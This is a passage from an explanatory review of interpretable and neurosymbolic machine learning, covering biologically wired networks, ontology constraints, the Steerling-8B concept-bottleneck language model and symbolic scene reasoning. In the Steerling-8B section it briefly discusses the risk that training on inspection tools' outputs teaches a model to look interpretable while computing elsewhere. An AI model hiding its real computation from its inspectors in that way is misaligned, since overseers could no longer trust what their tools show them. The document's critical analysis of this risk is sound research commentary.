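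DCell predicted growth almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. About a fifth of its subsystems (484) accounted for 80% of the importance for its predictions. *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model* (2024) applies the same design to human biology, with a set of neurons for each of 2,086 processes. *Deep GONet* (2021) uses a training penalty to encourage, but not require, connections that follow the Gene Ontology.

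P-NET applies the idea to prostate cancer. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, trained it to distinguish primary tumours from advanced ones that resist treatment. It has one neuron for each gene, and each of these receives three inputs: whether the gene has mutated, whether the tumour has extra copies of it, and whether the gene is missing. Above the genes are five layers of pathways from the Reactome database, which groups genes and reactions by the biological process they take part in. The output of each layer is

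y = f((M ∗ W)ᵀx + b)

where x is the output of the layer below, W holds the adjustable weights, b is a set of offsets and f keeps the result between −1 and 1. M is a table of ones and zeros copied from the database, and the symbol ∗ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose a pathway contains the genes *TP53* and *MDM4* but not *AR*. Its column in M is then (1, 1, 0), and its neuron computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), whatever happens to *AR*. This leaves about 71,000 weights, while a network with the same neurons and every possible connection would have more than 270 million.

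Elmarakeby and colleagues used data on 1,013 tumours. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it would rank a random advanced tumour above a random primary one 93% of the time. It beat several standard methods, and with up to 500 training samples it also beat a fully connected network with the same number of weights. The researchers then ranked the genes by influence on the prediction. The list included well-known cancer genes and a less expected one, *MDM4*. When they disabled *MDM4* in four lines of prostate cancer cells, the number of living cells fell by about 50% to 80%.

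Unlike concept bottlenecks, these networks are trained without a loss that compares the "DNA repair" neurons with a measurement of DNA repair. This difference is easy to miss in the diagrams. The neurons get their name only from their position, and they can learn to represent anything their inputs allow. P-NET also attaches a separate predictor to each hidden layer and averages the results, so some information reaches the answer without passing through the higher pathways.

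### The random-wiring test

If the biology in a network's wiring matters, the network should do worse when its connections are random. Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparsity is All You Need* on 15 published models, including P-NET. They replaced the connections from the pathway database with random ones, keeping the number of connections per neuron the same. The random versions were therefore just as sparse, with the same small share of possible connections, but they grouped genes at random. The researchers trained each version on 20 random splits of the data.

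The real pathways gave no significant advantage in any of the 15 models. In three, the random version was significantly better, though by small margins. P-NET's average AUC was 0.899 with the real database, 0.896 with random links between genes and pathways, 0.887 with random links between pathways, and 0.892 with both sets of links randomized. The results varied by more than 0.02 from one data split to another, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

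Thirty different randomisations of five of the models gave similar results, so the findings did not depend on one particular random wiring. The settings did not favour random wiring either, since the researchers used the original settings or tuned them for the version with real pathways. The sparsity of the real pathways did no better than the best arbitrary level in the five models they tested, and in two of them it did significantly worse.

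This result undermines interpretation more than prediction. In one cancer model, 21 of the 100 most important features in the real version were already known to be related to tumours, compared with 20 of the top 100 in the randomly wired version. A sensible list of genes is therefore no evidence that the pathway neurons represent the pathways they are named after. The *MDM4* experiment supports a role for that gene, but it would have done so even if the gene had been found using random wiring.

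Still, the results are noisy and come from small data sets, so they do not rule out a modest benefit from the real pathways. Caranzano and colleagues suggest that the databases may be the problem, because they omit many genes and describe pathways as fixed even though disease changes them. They also did not test DCell, which learned from millions of genotypes instead of about a thousand tumours.

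Other work supports the same conclusion about interpretation. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) trained the same network repeatedly on the same data and found that the importance of its nodes varied with the random starting weights. Some nodes also scored highly only because of their position in the network. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), a critical review, concluded that these networks predict about as well as denser ones, and found only 22 papers that compared their model with another biologically informed design.

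Nordenstorm, Baghdassarian and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, are more optimistic and suggest that training removes false connections. This would make errors in a database less harmful and help explain why networks with partly wrong wiring can perform so well, but it leaves open whether the correct connections add anything.

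### Axioms as a training penalty

An ontology also contains rules, called axioms. Two common kinds are "every A is a B" and "nothing is both C and D". In *A semantic loss for ontology classification*, Flügel, Glauer and colleagues (2024) taught both kinds to a network that sorts molecules into 997 classes from ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals. The network reads each molecule as a string of characters and gives every class a probability. The classes come with 19,308 rules of the first kind and 31,416 of the second.

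The method adds a penalty for each rule that the probabilities break:

- for "every A is a B", the penalty is p_A(1 − p_B)
- for "nothing is both C and D", the penalty is p_C p_D

An ontology might include the rule that every alcohol is an organic compound. If the network gives "alcohol" 0.9 and "organic compound" 0.3, the penalty is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. Raising "organic compound" to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.09.

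Without the penalty, the network broke rules of the first kind about 13,000 times on the test molecules, or in 0.31% of the cases where a rule applied. With it, the number fell to between 81 and 247, depending on the version. Violations of the second kind fell from 171 to none. Because the penalty uses only the network's own probabilities, the researchers could also apply it to 200,000 unlabelled molecules. This made the network more consistent on hazardous chemicals unlike those in its labelled data, but less accurate on the labelled chemicals.

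The standard penalty also lowered the average F1 score across classes, which falls when a network misses members of a class or admits non-members, from 0.65 to 0.59. This is probably because the network can reduce the penalty by lowering its output for the narrower class, even when that class is correct. In the alcohol example, lowering "alcohol" to 0.1 would reduce the penalty to 0.07, even though the molecule is an alcohol. The narrower class has fewer training examples to counteract this, so the network can become consistent by assigning low outputs to rare classes. Flügel and colleagues then changed the penalty so that it raises the output for the broader class more strongly than it lowers the output for the narrower one. The F1 score rose to 0.64, and the network stayed almost as consistent.

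### Axioms as a final layer

A penalty reduces violations but can't rule them out. *DeepPheno* (2020), which predicts the effects of losing a gene, has a fixed output layer that stores the hierarchy. The layer gives each class the highest score among itself and its subclasses, so in a hierarchy of chemicals, "organic compound" could never score below "alcohol". This did better than training without the hierarchy and correcting the answers afterwards.

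Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026), in *CASPER*, guarantee a much wider range of rules. Their layer, Casper, goes through the output variables in an order that the user chooses:

1. It works out which values of the next variable the rules still allow, given the values already fixed.
2. If the network's favourite value is allowed, the layer leaves it alone.
3. Otherwise the layer picks the allowed value with the highest probability and shifts just enough probability to make it win.

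Suppose Casper has already set "alcohol" to yes. The only value then allowed for "organic compound" is yes, but the network gives yes 0.3 and no 0.7. The layer makes the two values nearly equal, with yes slightly higher, for example 0.505 for yes and 0.495 for no. Beforehand, a program combines the rules so that an early choice never leaves a later variable without an allowed value. This step takes exponential time in the worst case. The two kinds of axiom above should be easy, because each links only two classes, and combining two such rules gives another rule about two classes.

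Konathala and colleagues tested Casper on sums of handwritten digits, Sudoku and paths across maps from a computer game, not on an ontology. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, an ordinary network drew a connected path to the goal 6.4% of the time. With Casper, every path was valid, but only 12.1% were optimal, against 5.1% without it, so guaranteeing that an answer obeys the rules does not guarantee that it is right.

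They also trained a network with the layer and then removed the layer. The share of valid paths fell to 9.4%, barely above the ordinary network's. Adding the layer to an ordinary network without retraining made every path valid and 11.5% of them optimal. The layer was therefore responsible for nearly all of the compliance, and the network had learned little about what makes a path valid.

Flügel and colleagues argue for a training penalty because later uses of the network require it to have learned the ontology's structure. They call correcting the outputs afterwards superficial. Their network's outputs did become consistent without any correction. But the network computes its class probabilities last, so nothing inside it has to use them. A network that answered "no" to all 997 classes would satisfy every rule of both kinds without having learned any chemistry. Consistent outputs are therefore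 weak evidence that a network computes through the ontology, in the sense that changing its internal representation of "alcohol" would change whatever follows from being an alcohol.

Axioms can have more effect at the bottleneck, where a later step depends on the concepts. Flügel and colleagues mention a car whose vision network labels a traffic light both red and green, a contradiction that the rules controlling the car may not be able to handle. Suppose the network gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "green" 0.7. A layer like Casper would remove the contradiction by keeping whichever label it processed first and rejecting the other, so the car would brake if that label was red and drive on if it was green. The axiom only rules out the light being both colors at once, so the correct label still has to be determined from the image.

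## Can a large language model be made to predict through named concepts?

Ten concepts are enough to grade a knee x-ray, but a language model has to predict words in recipes, court rulings and computer programs, and no profession has written a list of concepts that covers them all. In 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a layer of 33,732 named concepts just before its output. The layer divides the score of every possible word exactly into contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. Adding the layer seems to reduce performance only slightly. The published results do not establish how much of a prediction comes from the named concepts, and most of the network's computation happens before the concept layer.

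Earlier concept bottlenecks for language models used much shorter lists of concepts. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* to define concepts for particular collections of text, such as reviews and news stories. The news concepts included world, sport, business and technology. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), who describe Steerling-8B in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, consider such lists good but far too narrow for a model that learns from general text.

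### A list drawn from the training text

Madsen and colleagues made their own list in five steps:

1. They sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks, mostly of 150 to 256 tokens.
2. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1, gave each chunk 10 to 15 free-form tags for features such as its subject, purpose and tone. A passage about fishing in the Pokémon cartoons got "anime", "fishing-techniques" and "lighthearted", among others. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
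3. The researchers placed the tags in a space where similar meanings lie close together and grouped them into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" should share a cluster. They discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not belong together.
4. Mistral-Small wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. The final list, which includes about 80 labels for tone, has 33,732 entries.
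5. They trained a smaller network, the annotator, to assign these concepts to any chunk, and ran it over 11 billion chunks containing about 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels were less accurate when the annotator assigned them to new text. Mistral-Small rated how relevant each concept was to its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Concepts derived directly from the tags averaged 3.50, while those the annotator assigned to new text averaged 2.94. People rated small samples of the earlier labels about 0.4 higher, so the true figures may be somewhat better. A missing label also does not mean that the concept is absent from the chunk.

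### Splitting the score of a word

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens that training has blanked out and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. At each position, a transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary model converts h directly into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Steerling-8B first rebuilds it as a sum:

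h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts, meaning those on the list. Each has a learned direction Kᵢ, which is another list of 4,096 numbers. A small network uses h to estimate how strongly each concept is present, as a number kᵢ between 0 and 1, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The second part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names or labels during training. The remainder is ε = h − k̂ − û. In the finished model, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones contribute to these sums at each position.

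Every token y has its own list of weights, W_y. Multiplying these by the rebuilt state gives the token's score:

score(y) = W_y·k̂ + W_y·û + W_y·ε

This split is exact because the last step is linear. Suppose the model is filling the gap in "The judge dismissed the ___" and "appeal" is a single token. With invented numbers, the score for "appeal" could break down as follows.

| Part | Strength × effect on "appeal" | Contribution |
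|---|---|---|
| Known: legal proceedings | 0.9 × 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Known: formal tone | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unknown concept A | 0.8 × 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Unknown concept B | 0.5 × (−0.6) | −0.3 |
| Remainder | | 0.8 |
| Total | | 5.0 |

The known concepts contribute 2.9, the unknown ones 1.3 and the remainder 0.8. If a user sets "legal proceedings" to zero and holds the other parts fixed, the score falls by exactly 2.7.

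### Four losses and a schedule

Training combines four losses:

- The prediction loss penalises wrong tokens, using the rebuilt state h̄.
- The concept loss compares the known concepts with the annotator's labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once. If its strength at three positions is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
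- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match whatever is left of h after subtracting the directions of the known concepts that the labels say are present.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, to discourage the unknown concepts from duplicating the known ones.

The prediction loss could still push a known concept to carry information that its name does not cover, a problem called concept leakage. To limit this, Madsen and colleagues at first always used the true labels instead of the network's estimates to build h̄. They used the true labels half the time by the midpoint of the main training run, and reduced this to zero during a final stage of 150 billion tokens because true labels are not available when the model is in use.

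They tested the schedule on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. They used Mistral-Small to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores its direction raised most. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when they kept using true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased the labels out early, although the model predicted text equally well in both cases. Accurate prediction did not keep the concepts close to their names, so training had to enforce the match separately.

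### What the concept layer costs

Madsen and colleagues measured how much the concept layer reduces performance by training models of many sizes with and without it, using both diffusion and ordinary next-token prediction. They conclude that the reduction is small and stays constant across three orders of magnitude of compute. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, using three sizes of each kind of model.

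The direct comparisons cover a narrower range. The compute budgets in the main experiment span a factor of 17 for models without the layer and 31 for models with it. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only when Steerling-8B is included. That model used about 250 times as much compute as the largest test budget, and it has no counterpart without the layer. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. That is a good prediction for such a large extrapolation, but it does not measure how well a model without the layer would have done with the same data and compute.

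The layer accounts for about 89% of the parameters in the smallest test model and 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues expect the share to fall below 1% in the largest models, but only if the list of concepts stays the same length, and they hope to extend it to millions. Each known concept currently uses 4,096 numbers to detect it and another 4,096 for its direction. A million concepts built this way would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as Steerling-8B has in total, so a much longer list would need a more compact design.

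Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, about 11% below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It scored higher than LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap widened after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparison models averaged 45.4%. The models differ in compute, data and design, so these gaps cannot be attributed to the concept layer. The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of all of them.

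### Do the names fit?

Madsen and colleagues tested the concepts on people, because a language model can give a plausible name to a meaningless cluster. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people saw only these words and tried to name the concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of their responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

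Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of these concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the names from the list averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from two kinds of similar concept averaged 2.72 and 2.08. So the names on the list are at least as good as those people write from the same evidence. But the words came from the labelled text and not from Steerling-8B, so the study tests the list, not whether the network uses each concept in the sense of its name.

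The evidence about the network itself is weaker. Mistral-Small rated the match between the concepts' names and their favoured tokens at 3.77 out of 5, but the same model had written the tags and the names. The reported concept loss of 0.002 is hard to interpret because it is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. When the annotator was tested, it assigned about eight concepts per chunk. At that rate, a network that gave every concept the same small probability regardless of the text would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B*, reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in new text, so the network can predict fairly well which concepts the annotator would assign.

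Madsen and colleagues also report that all their measures of interpretability improve as compute increases. The trend is clear in their small models, though the fitted curves leave a quarter to a half of the variation unexplained. Ismail and colleagues used different measures and found less improvement. In their larger models, the two pathways were more independent, but concept detection was about as accurate as in the smaller ones, and each concept focused about as narrowly on particular tokens.

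### How much do the named concepts contribute?

The main evidence that predictions go through concepts is a measure called concept contribution. It adds the absolute values of the known and unknown contributions to a token's score, then divides by the sum of the absolute values of all three parts. For "appeal", this gives (2.9 + 1.3)/5.0 = 0.84. The average was 0.876 for Steerling-8B and 0.893 for the version that follows instructions.

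These figures count the unnamed concepts as well as the named ones. If the named concepts contributed only 0.3 to "appeal" and the unnamed ones 3.9, the combined share would still be 0.84. Madsen and colleagues don't report a separate figure for the named concepts.

One of their smaller experiments suggests that the concept contribution depends a good deal on the unknown concepts. The researchers compared two test models that differed only in the capacity of the unnamed part, one with a full set of directions for the unknown concepts and one with a compressed set. The concept contribution was about 0.90 in the first and 0.80 in the second, while the known concepts matched their names equally well in both. The reconstruction loss also trains the unknown concepts to capture everything the labels miss, and the finished model can use four times as many of them at each position.

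The measure has two further weaknesses. It uses absolute sizes, so contributions that cancel each other still count. If the known concepts add 3 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 3 and the remainder adds 1, the concept contribution is 6/7, or 0.86, even though the final score equals the remainder. A concept that raised every token's score by 2.7 would also make a large contribution to each without changing any prediction, because only differences between scores affect which token the model chooses.

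Guide Labs released code that splits each token's score into its known, unknown and remaining parts, so outsiders can compute the missing figure. A more demanding test would remove both the unknown concepts and the remainder, then measure how well the model predicts from the named concepts alone.

People can still interpret some of the unnamed concepts after training by looking at which tokens they favour, but the resulting names are guesses. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples that respond to British spellings, to "you" in six languages and to typing errors. These distinctions are useful for prediction, and some would be unlikely to appear on a list of topics. Automatic coherence scores clustered around 0.20 to 0.30 for the unnamed concepts and 0.35 to 0.45 for the named ones, with considerable overlap.

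Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, another 2026 design, as forming each prediction from a mixture of a few learned prototypes instead of named concepts. Each prototype is tied to a group of similar training examples. A user can look up the examples behind a prediction but has to work out what they have in common.

### The remainder and the forbidden technique

In the 2025 design, Ismail and colleagues rebuilt the hidden state from known and unknown concepts alone, with no remainder, so every prediction had to go through those concepts. Madsen and colleagues restored the remainder because a test model trained without it did much worse. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with the remainder.

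The documentation for the released software calls the remainder a "small correction term", and the release announcement reports that removing it from the finished model had little effect on several benchmark scores. These results do not necessarily conflict, since the remainder may matter during training but not afterwards. But neither experiment removed the unknown concepts.

The remainder also makes the rebuilt state identical to the original, since k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h. The finished model's predictions therefore stay the same whatever concept strengths the layer estimates, unless someone edits those strengths. If the layer misjudged "legal proceedings" as 0.1 instead of 0.9, that concept's contribution to "appeal" would fall by 2.4, the remainder's would rise by 2.4, and the score would still be 5.0. This makes the remainder a residual channel and the constraint soft. To reduce the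 model's reliance on the remainder, the researchers randomly dropped parts of it during training, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in the final stage.

This bears on an objection from the LessWrong forum. In *simulus shortform*, simulus called the concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the outputs of the tools people use to inspect it. Such training could teach the model to produce reassuring outputs while its real computation happens elsewhere. In this case, simulus argued that the model could look interpretable even if the concepts credited with a prediction had no causal effect on that prediction.

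Madsen and colleagues do not fully answer this question, but they distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a concept's value. It is semantically faithful if the concept's name accurately describes what the concept encodes. They argue that their design guarantees causal faithfulness because each concept's direction is a term in the score. Leakage can still undermine semantic faithfulness. For example, if a concept named "sports" also encodes gender, the score is still computed correctly, but the name describes only part of what the concept encodes.

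This answers the claim that the concepts can have no effect, at least when someone edits them, but it does not show that the model relied on them for its original prediction. The remainder would have compensated for any other estimate of the concepts.

Steering experiments give more direct evidence of causal influence. The researchers steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's direction to the hidden state in the transformer's later layers. They tested 72 random concepts after the main training run, and Mistral-Small rated the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

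| Method | Presence of concept | Quality of text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering after the main run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering after the final stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The directions clearly influence what the model writes. But after the main training run, roughly a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The researchers associate this failure with rarer concepts. Both scores improved when they added training for steering during the final stage, so learning to detect a concept had not been enough to make steering with it reliable. Even after the extra training, steering produced lower-quality text than describing the concept in the prompt.

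### Topics, not situations

The concept layer runs after the transformer has computed the hidden state, and only a weighted sum follows. The layer cannot combine two concepts to infer a third. When the model fills in later tokens, the transformer uses its own earlier activations and the text so far, not the concept values. The named concepts can therefore help describe the computation's result without revealing the steps that led to it. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say that their guarantee covers specific questions about outputs, not "every neuron or attention head".

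The original concept bottlenecks have the same limitation, since most of their computation also takes place before the concepts. But a radiologist's ten concepts describe the knee in the image, while Steerling-8B's list mostly describes what a passage is about. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" have the same topics and tone. Continuing the story correctly depends on which animal is running away, and that information has to reach the output through something other than the topic labels.

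The list also has no rules for how a situation changes, so it is an ontology of subject matter without a world model. For the car at the junction, it might supply concepts such as road traffic and driving safety, but the braking rule depends on whether this light is red and how far away this stop line is.

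## Can a network turn an image into a symbolic scene for a program to reason over?

Steerling-8B's concepts mostly name topics, but to reason about a particular situation, a program needs a list of the objects in it, with their properties and positions. In a neurosymbolic pipeline, a vision network turns an image into such a list (the bottleneck), and a program (the inference layer) computes the answer from it. These systems reason exactly and can learn from few examples, but they have mostly worked in small, closed worlds whose vocabulary someone wrote out in advance.

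### From picture to table to answer

*Neural-Symbolic VQA* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents NS-VQA, a system that answers questions about pictures. The main test was CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders that vary in size, colour and material. CLEVR's questions come from 90 templates, and each is paired with the sequence of steps that answers it.

NS-VQA has three parts:

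- The scene parser finds each object in the image and records its size, shape, material, colour and position. It consists of two vision networks, which learned from 4,000 images with labels for every object.
- The question parser is a language network that translates the question into a program, such as "keep the red objects, then count them".
- The executor runs the program on the list of objects. It is ordinary Python code with one function for each operation, and it has no learned parameters.

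For one of the images, the scene parser produces this table, along with three coordinates for each object.

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Sphere | Rubber | Grey |
| 2 | Small | Cube | Metal | Grey |
| 3 | Large | Cylinder | Rubber | Grey |
| 4 | Large | Sphere | Metal | Red |
| 5 | Small | Sphere | Metal | Red |
| 6 | Small | Cube | Rubber | Yellow |

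The question describes a grey ball of the same size as the cylinder and asks for its material. The question parser turns this into eight operations, which the executor runs in order:

1. Start with the whole scene: objects 1 to 6.
2. Keep the cylinders: object 3.
3. Take the only object left: object 3.
4. Find the other objects of the same size: objects 1 and 4.
5. Keep the grey ones: object 1.
6. Keep the spheres: object 1.
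7. Take the only object left: object 1.
8. Read off its material: rubber.

The executor never sees the image. It works from a description that takes up less than 100 bytes.

NS-VQA answered 99.8% of the CLEVR questions correctly, compared with 92.6% for people. The best earlier systems were already close to 99%, so its main advantage was that it needed few annotated programs. Yi and colleagues first trained the question parser on 270 questions paired with the correct program, three for each template, whereas several competitors had used about 700,000. With 90 programs, accuracy was only 74.4%.

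The figure of 270 leaves out a second stage of training, which used all the training questions with only their answers. The parser generated a program for each question, the executor ran it, and the parser was rewarded if the answer was correct. When every question came with its program, 9,000 questions were enough to reach the same accuracy.

A harder version of CLEVR exposed NS-VQA's dependence on its vision network. In the training images, cubes were always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders were always red, green, purple or cyan. The test images swapped the two sets of colours. NS-VQA's accuracy fell to 63.9%, below all four neural systems in the comparison, because its vision network had learned to judge shape by colour. The researchers then trained a separate network to recognise shapes from greyscale images, which raised accuracy on the swapped colours to 98.4% without any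 change to the question parser or the executor. Separating the parts let them fix one without changing the others, although someone first had to work out what had gone wrong.

### Learning digits from their sums

Yi and colleagues needed labels for every object in their 4,000 images. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) showed how a vision network can learn its concepts from final answers alone. In its best-known task, each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and the sum of the digits, with no labels for the individual digits.

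For each image, the network outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. A logic program contains the rule that the answer is the sum of the two digits. The probability of a sum s is therefore the total over all pairs of digits that add up to s:

P(s) = Σ p₁(a) p₂(b), over all pairs with a + b = s

Here p₁(a) is the probability that the first image shows a, and p₂(b) is the probability that the second shows b. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the method, works through a pair whose sum is 1. Suppose the network gives these probabilities:

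| | Digit 0 | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First image | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second image | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The digits must be 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, so

P(1) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.50

Training tries to raise this probability towards 1. Increasing p₁(0) by 0.01 would raise it by 0.006, because the second image has a probability of 0.6 of being a 1. Increasing p₁(1) by the same amount would raise it by only 0.002. The error therefore pushes the network towards reading the first image as a 0 three times as strongly as towards reading it as a 1. For any parameter θ in the vision network, the chain rule of calculus gives

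dL/dθ = dL/dP × Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ)(∂pᵢ/∂θ)

where L is the loss and the pᵢ are the network's output probabilities. The logic program supplies ∂P/∂pᵢ, such as the 0.6 above, and the network supplies the rest in the usual way.

Many sums together determine the digits, although a single sum rarely determines both digits in its pair. A sum of 0 can only come from two zeros. Once the network recognises zeros, it can learn what a 1 looks like from pairs that contain a zero and add up to 1, and so on up to 9.

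The longer account compares DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that learned to predict the sum directly from the two images.

| Training pairs | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The rule saves data because DeepProbLog has to learn only 10 digits, while the ordinary network has to learn the sums of 100 digit combinations. With 300 pairs, though, DeepProbLog's results varied widely from run to run. When its digit network was reused with a program for adding two-digit numbers, it got 93.4% of the sums right without further training. An ordinary network trained on 15,000 two-digit sums got 60.9% right.

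The method depends on the final answers constraining the concepts tightly enough. Otherwise, the network can learn wrong concepts that still give right answers.

The program can be almost anything, as long as it gives a definite answer for each combination of concepts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable, meaning that small changes in its input must produce smooth changes in its output. The formula for P(s) is a smooth function of the network's probabilities even though addition works only on whole digits.

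Exact totals are not always necessary either. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to identify 11 plant species from 330 images of leaves. The networks predicted each leaf's margin, shape and texture, and a fixed decision tree turned these into a species. Exact calculation gave 80.8% accuracy. A method that sampled features from the network's probabilities and rewarded correct answers reached 79.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. There are at most 120 combinations of features, so sampling often finds a correct one.

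### Finding objects without labels

The digit task avoids one of the hardest parts of describing a scene, because each image contains exactly one digit. Object-centric learning tries to make a network divide a scene into separate objects without being told where they are or how many there are. The most influential method, Slot Attention from 2020, tries to give each object its own slot, a separate list of numbers. It works as follows:

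1. A network converts the image into a grid of features, each describing a small patch.
2. A fixed number of slots start with random values.
3. The slots compete for each patch. The network scores how well the patch matches each slot and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12.
4. Each slot updates its numbers using the patches it won, and the competition repeats for a few rounds.
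5. A decoder draws part of the image from each slot. Training reduces the difference between the combined drawing and the original.

A slot is too small to describe the whole image, so the network does better if each slot covers a region whose parts go together. In simple scenes, these regions are usually objects. But this division comes from the design's inductive bias, and the training signal doesn't define what an object is.

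The approach works well on plain shapes like those in CLEVR but has worked poorly on photographs, where texture and lighting vary within a single object. Later methods therefore no longer train the slots to reproduce pixels. Dinosaur, for example, trains them to reproduce the features that a large pretrained vision network computes from the image.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these later methods with two segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from images with the outlines already marked. The test images were synthetic but fairly realistic, with scanned objects against detailed backgrounds. The score measures how closely each true object overlaps with its best-matching predicted region, and a perfect match scores 100.

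| Method | Type | 3–10 objects | 11–23 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaur | Slots | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | Slots | 43.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-Dinosaur | Slots | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| HQES | Segmentation | 65.4 | 63.8 |
| SAM | Segmentation | 73.5 | 69.7 |

The segmentation models did far better than the slot methods, especially when there were many objects, even though they had not trained on these kinds of scenes. The gap was smaller on a measure that ignores the background and depends only on whether pixels of the same object are grouped together. On that measure, SAM scored 79.7 in the simpler scenes and the best slot method scored 73.3.

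The evidence on natural images is less direct. Rubinstein and colleagues used the outlines to isolate objects from misleading backgrounds before classifying them. Accuracy on ImageNet-D, a set of realistic generated images, was 78.5% with outlines from HQES and 71.5% with outlines from FT-Dinosaur. HQES also did better on their other tests, some of which use real photographs. These results depend on picking the right object from all those outlined, a problem the researchers consider unsolved. One of their two selection methods used the correct label, which would not be available in practice.

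Segmentation models have therefore overtaken slots at finding objects, at least everyday objects of the kinds people have already outlined in large numbers. Slots could still be useful for kinds of images in which nobody has outlined the objects. Research on slots continues. *MetaSlot* (2025) aims to let the number of slots vary, and *When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes merging slots. But Rubinstein and colleagues found little evidence that dividing a scene into objects lets a network learn from less data.

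Neither approach completes the list that NS-VQA's executor needs. An outline shows where an object is but does not label it "rubber" or "cylinder", and slots are also unnamed. Someone still has to supply the vocabulary and enough labels or rules to connect it to the image.

### Why the worlds stay small

NS-VQA can answer only questions that can be expressed with the operations built into its executor. Its accuracy was about 67% on questions that people had written freely about CLEVR images. To move the system to Minecraft scenes, Yi and colleagues had to define new categories such as "wolf" and "tree", add the direction each creature faces, and generate new training questions. The system then reached 87.3% accuracy with 500 annotated programs. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) point out that there is no general set of conditions for telling when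 built-in knowledge will help a network learn. Designers have to find this out for each domain.

Most of the remaining errors in Minecraft came from objects largely hidden behind others, and the executor cannot correct such errors. Small error rates also add up. If a network reads each digit correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all 16 digits in an addition problem with two eight-digit numbers correctly only about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶).

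### The cost of considering every combination

Training from final answers is also difficult because the number of combinations grows very quickly. Two one-digit numbers have 100 possible combinations of digits, while two eight-digit numbers have 10¹⁶, and adding up the probability of each one would take far too long. No efficient method is known for the general version of this calculation, which Marra and colleagues note is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

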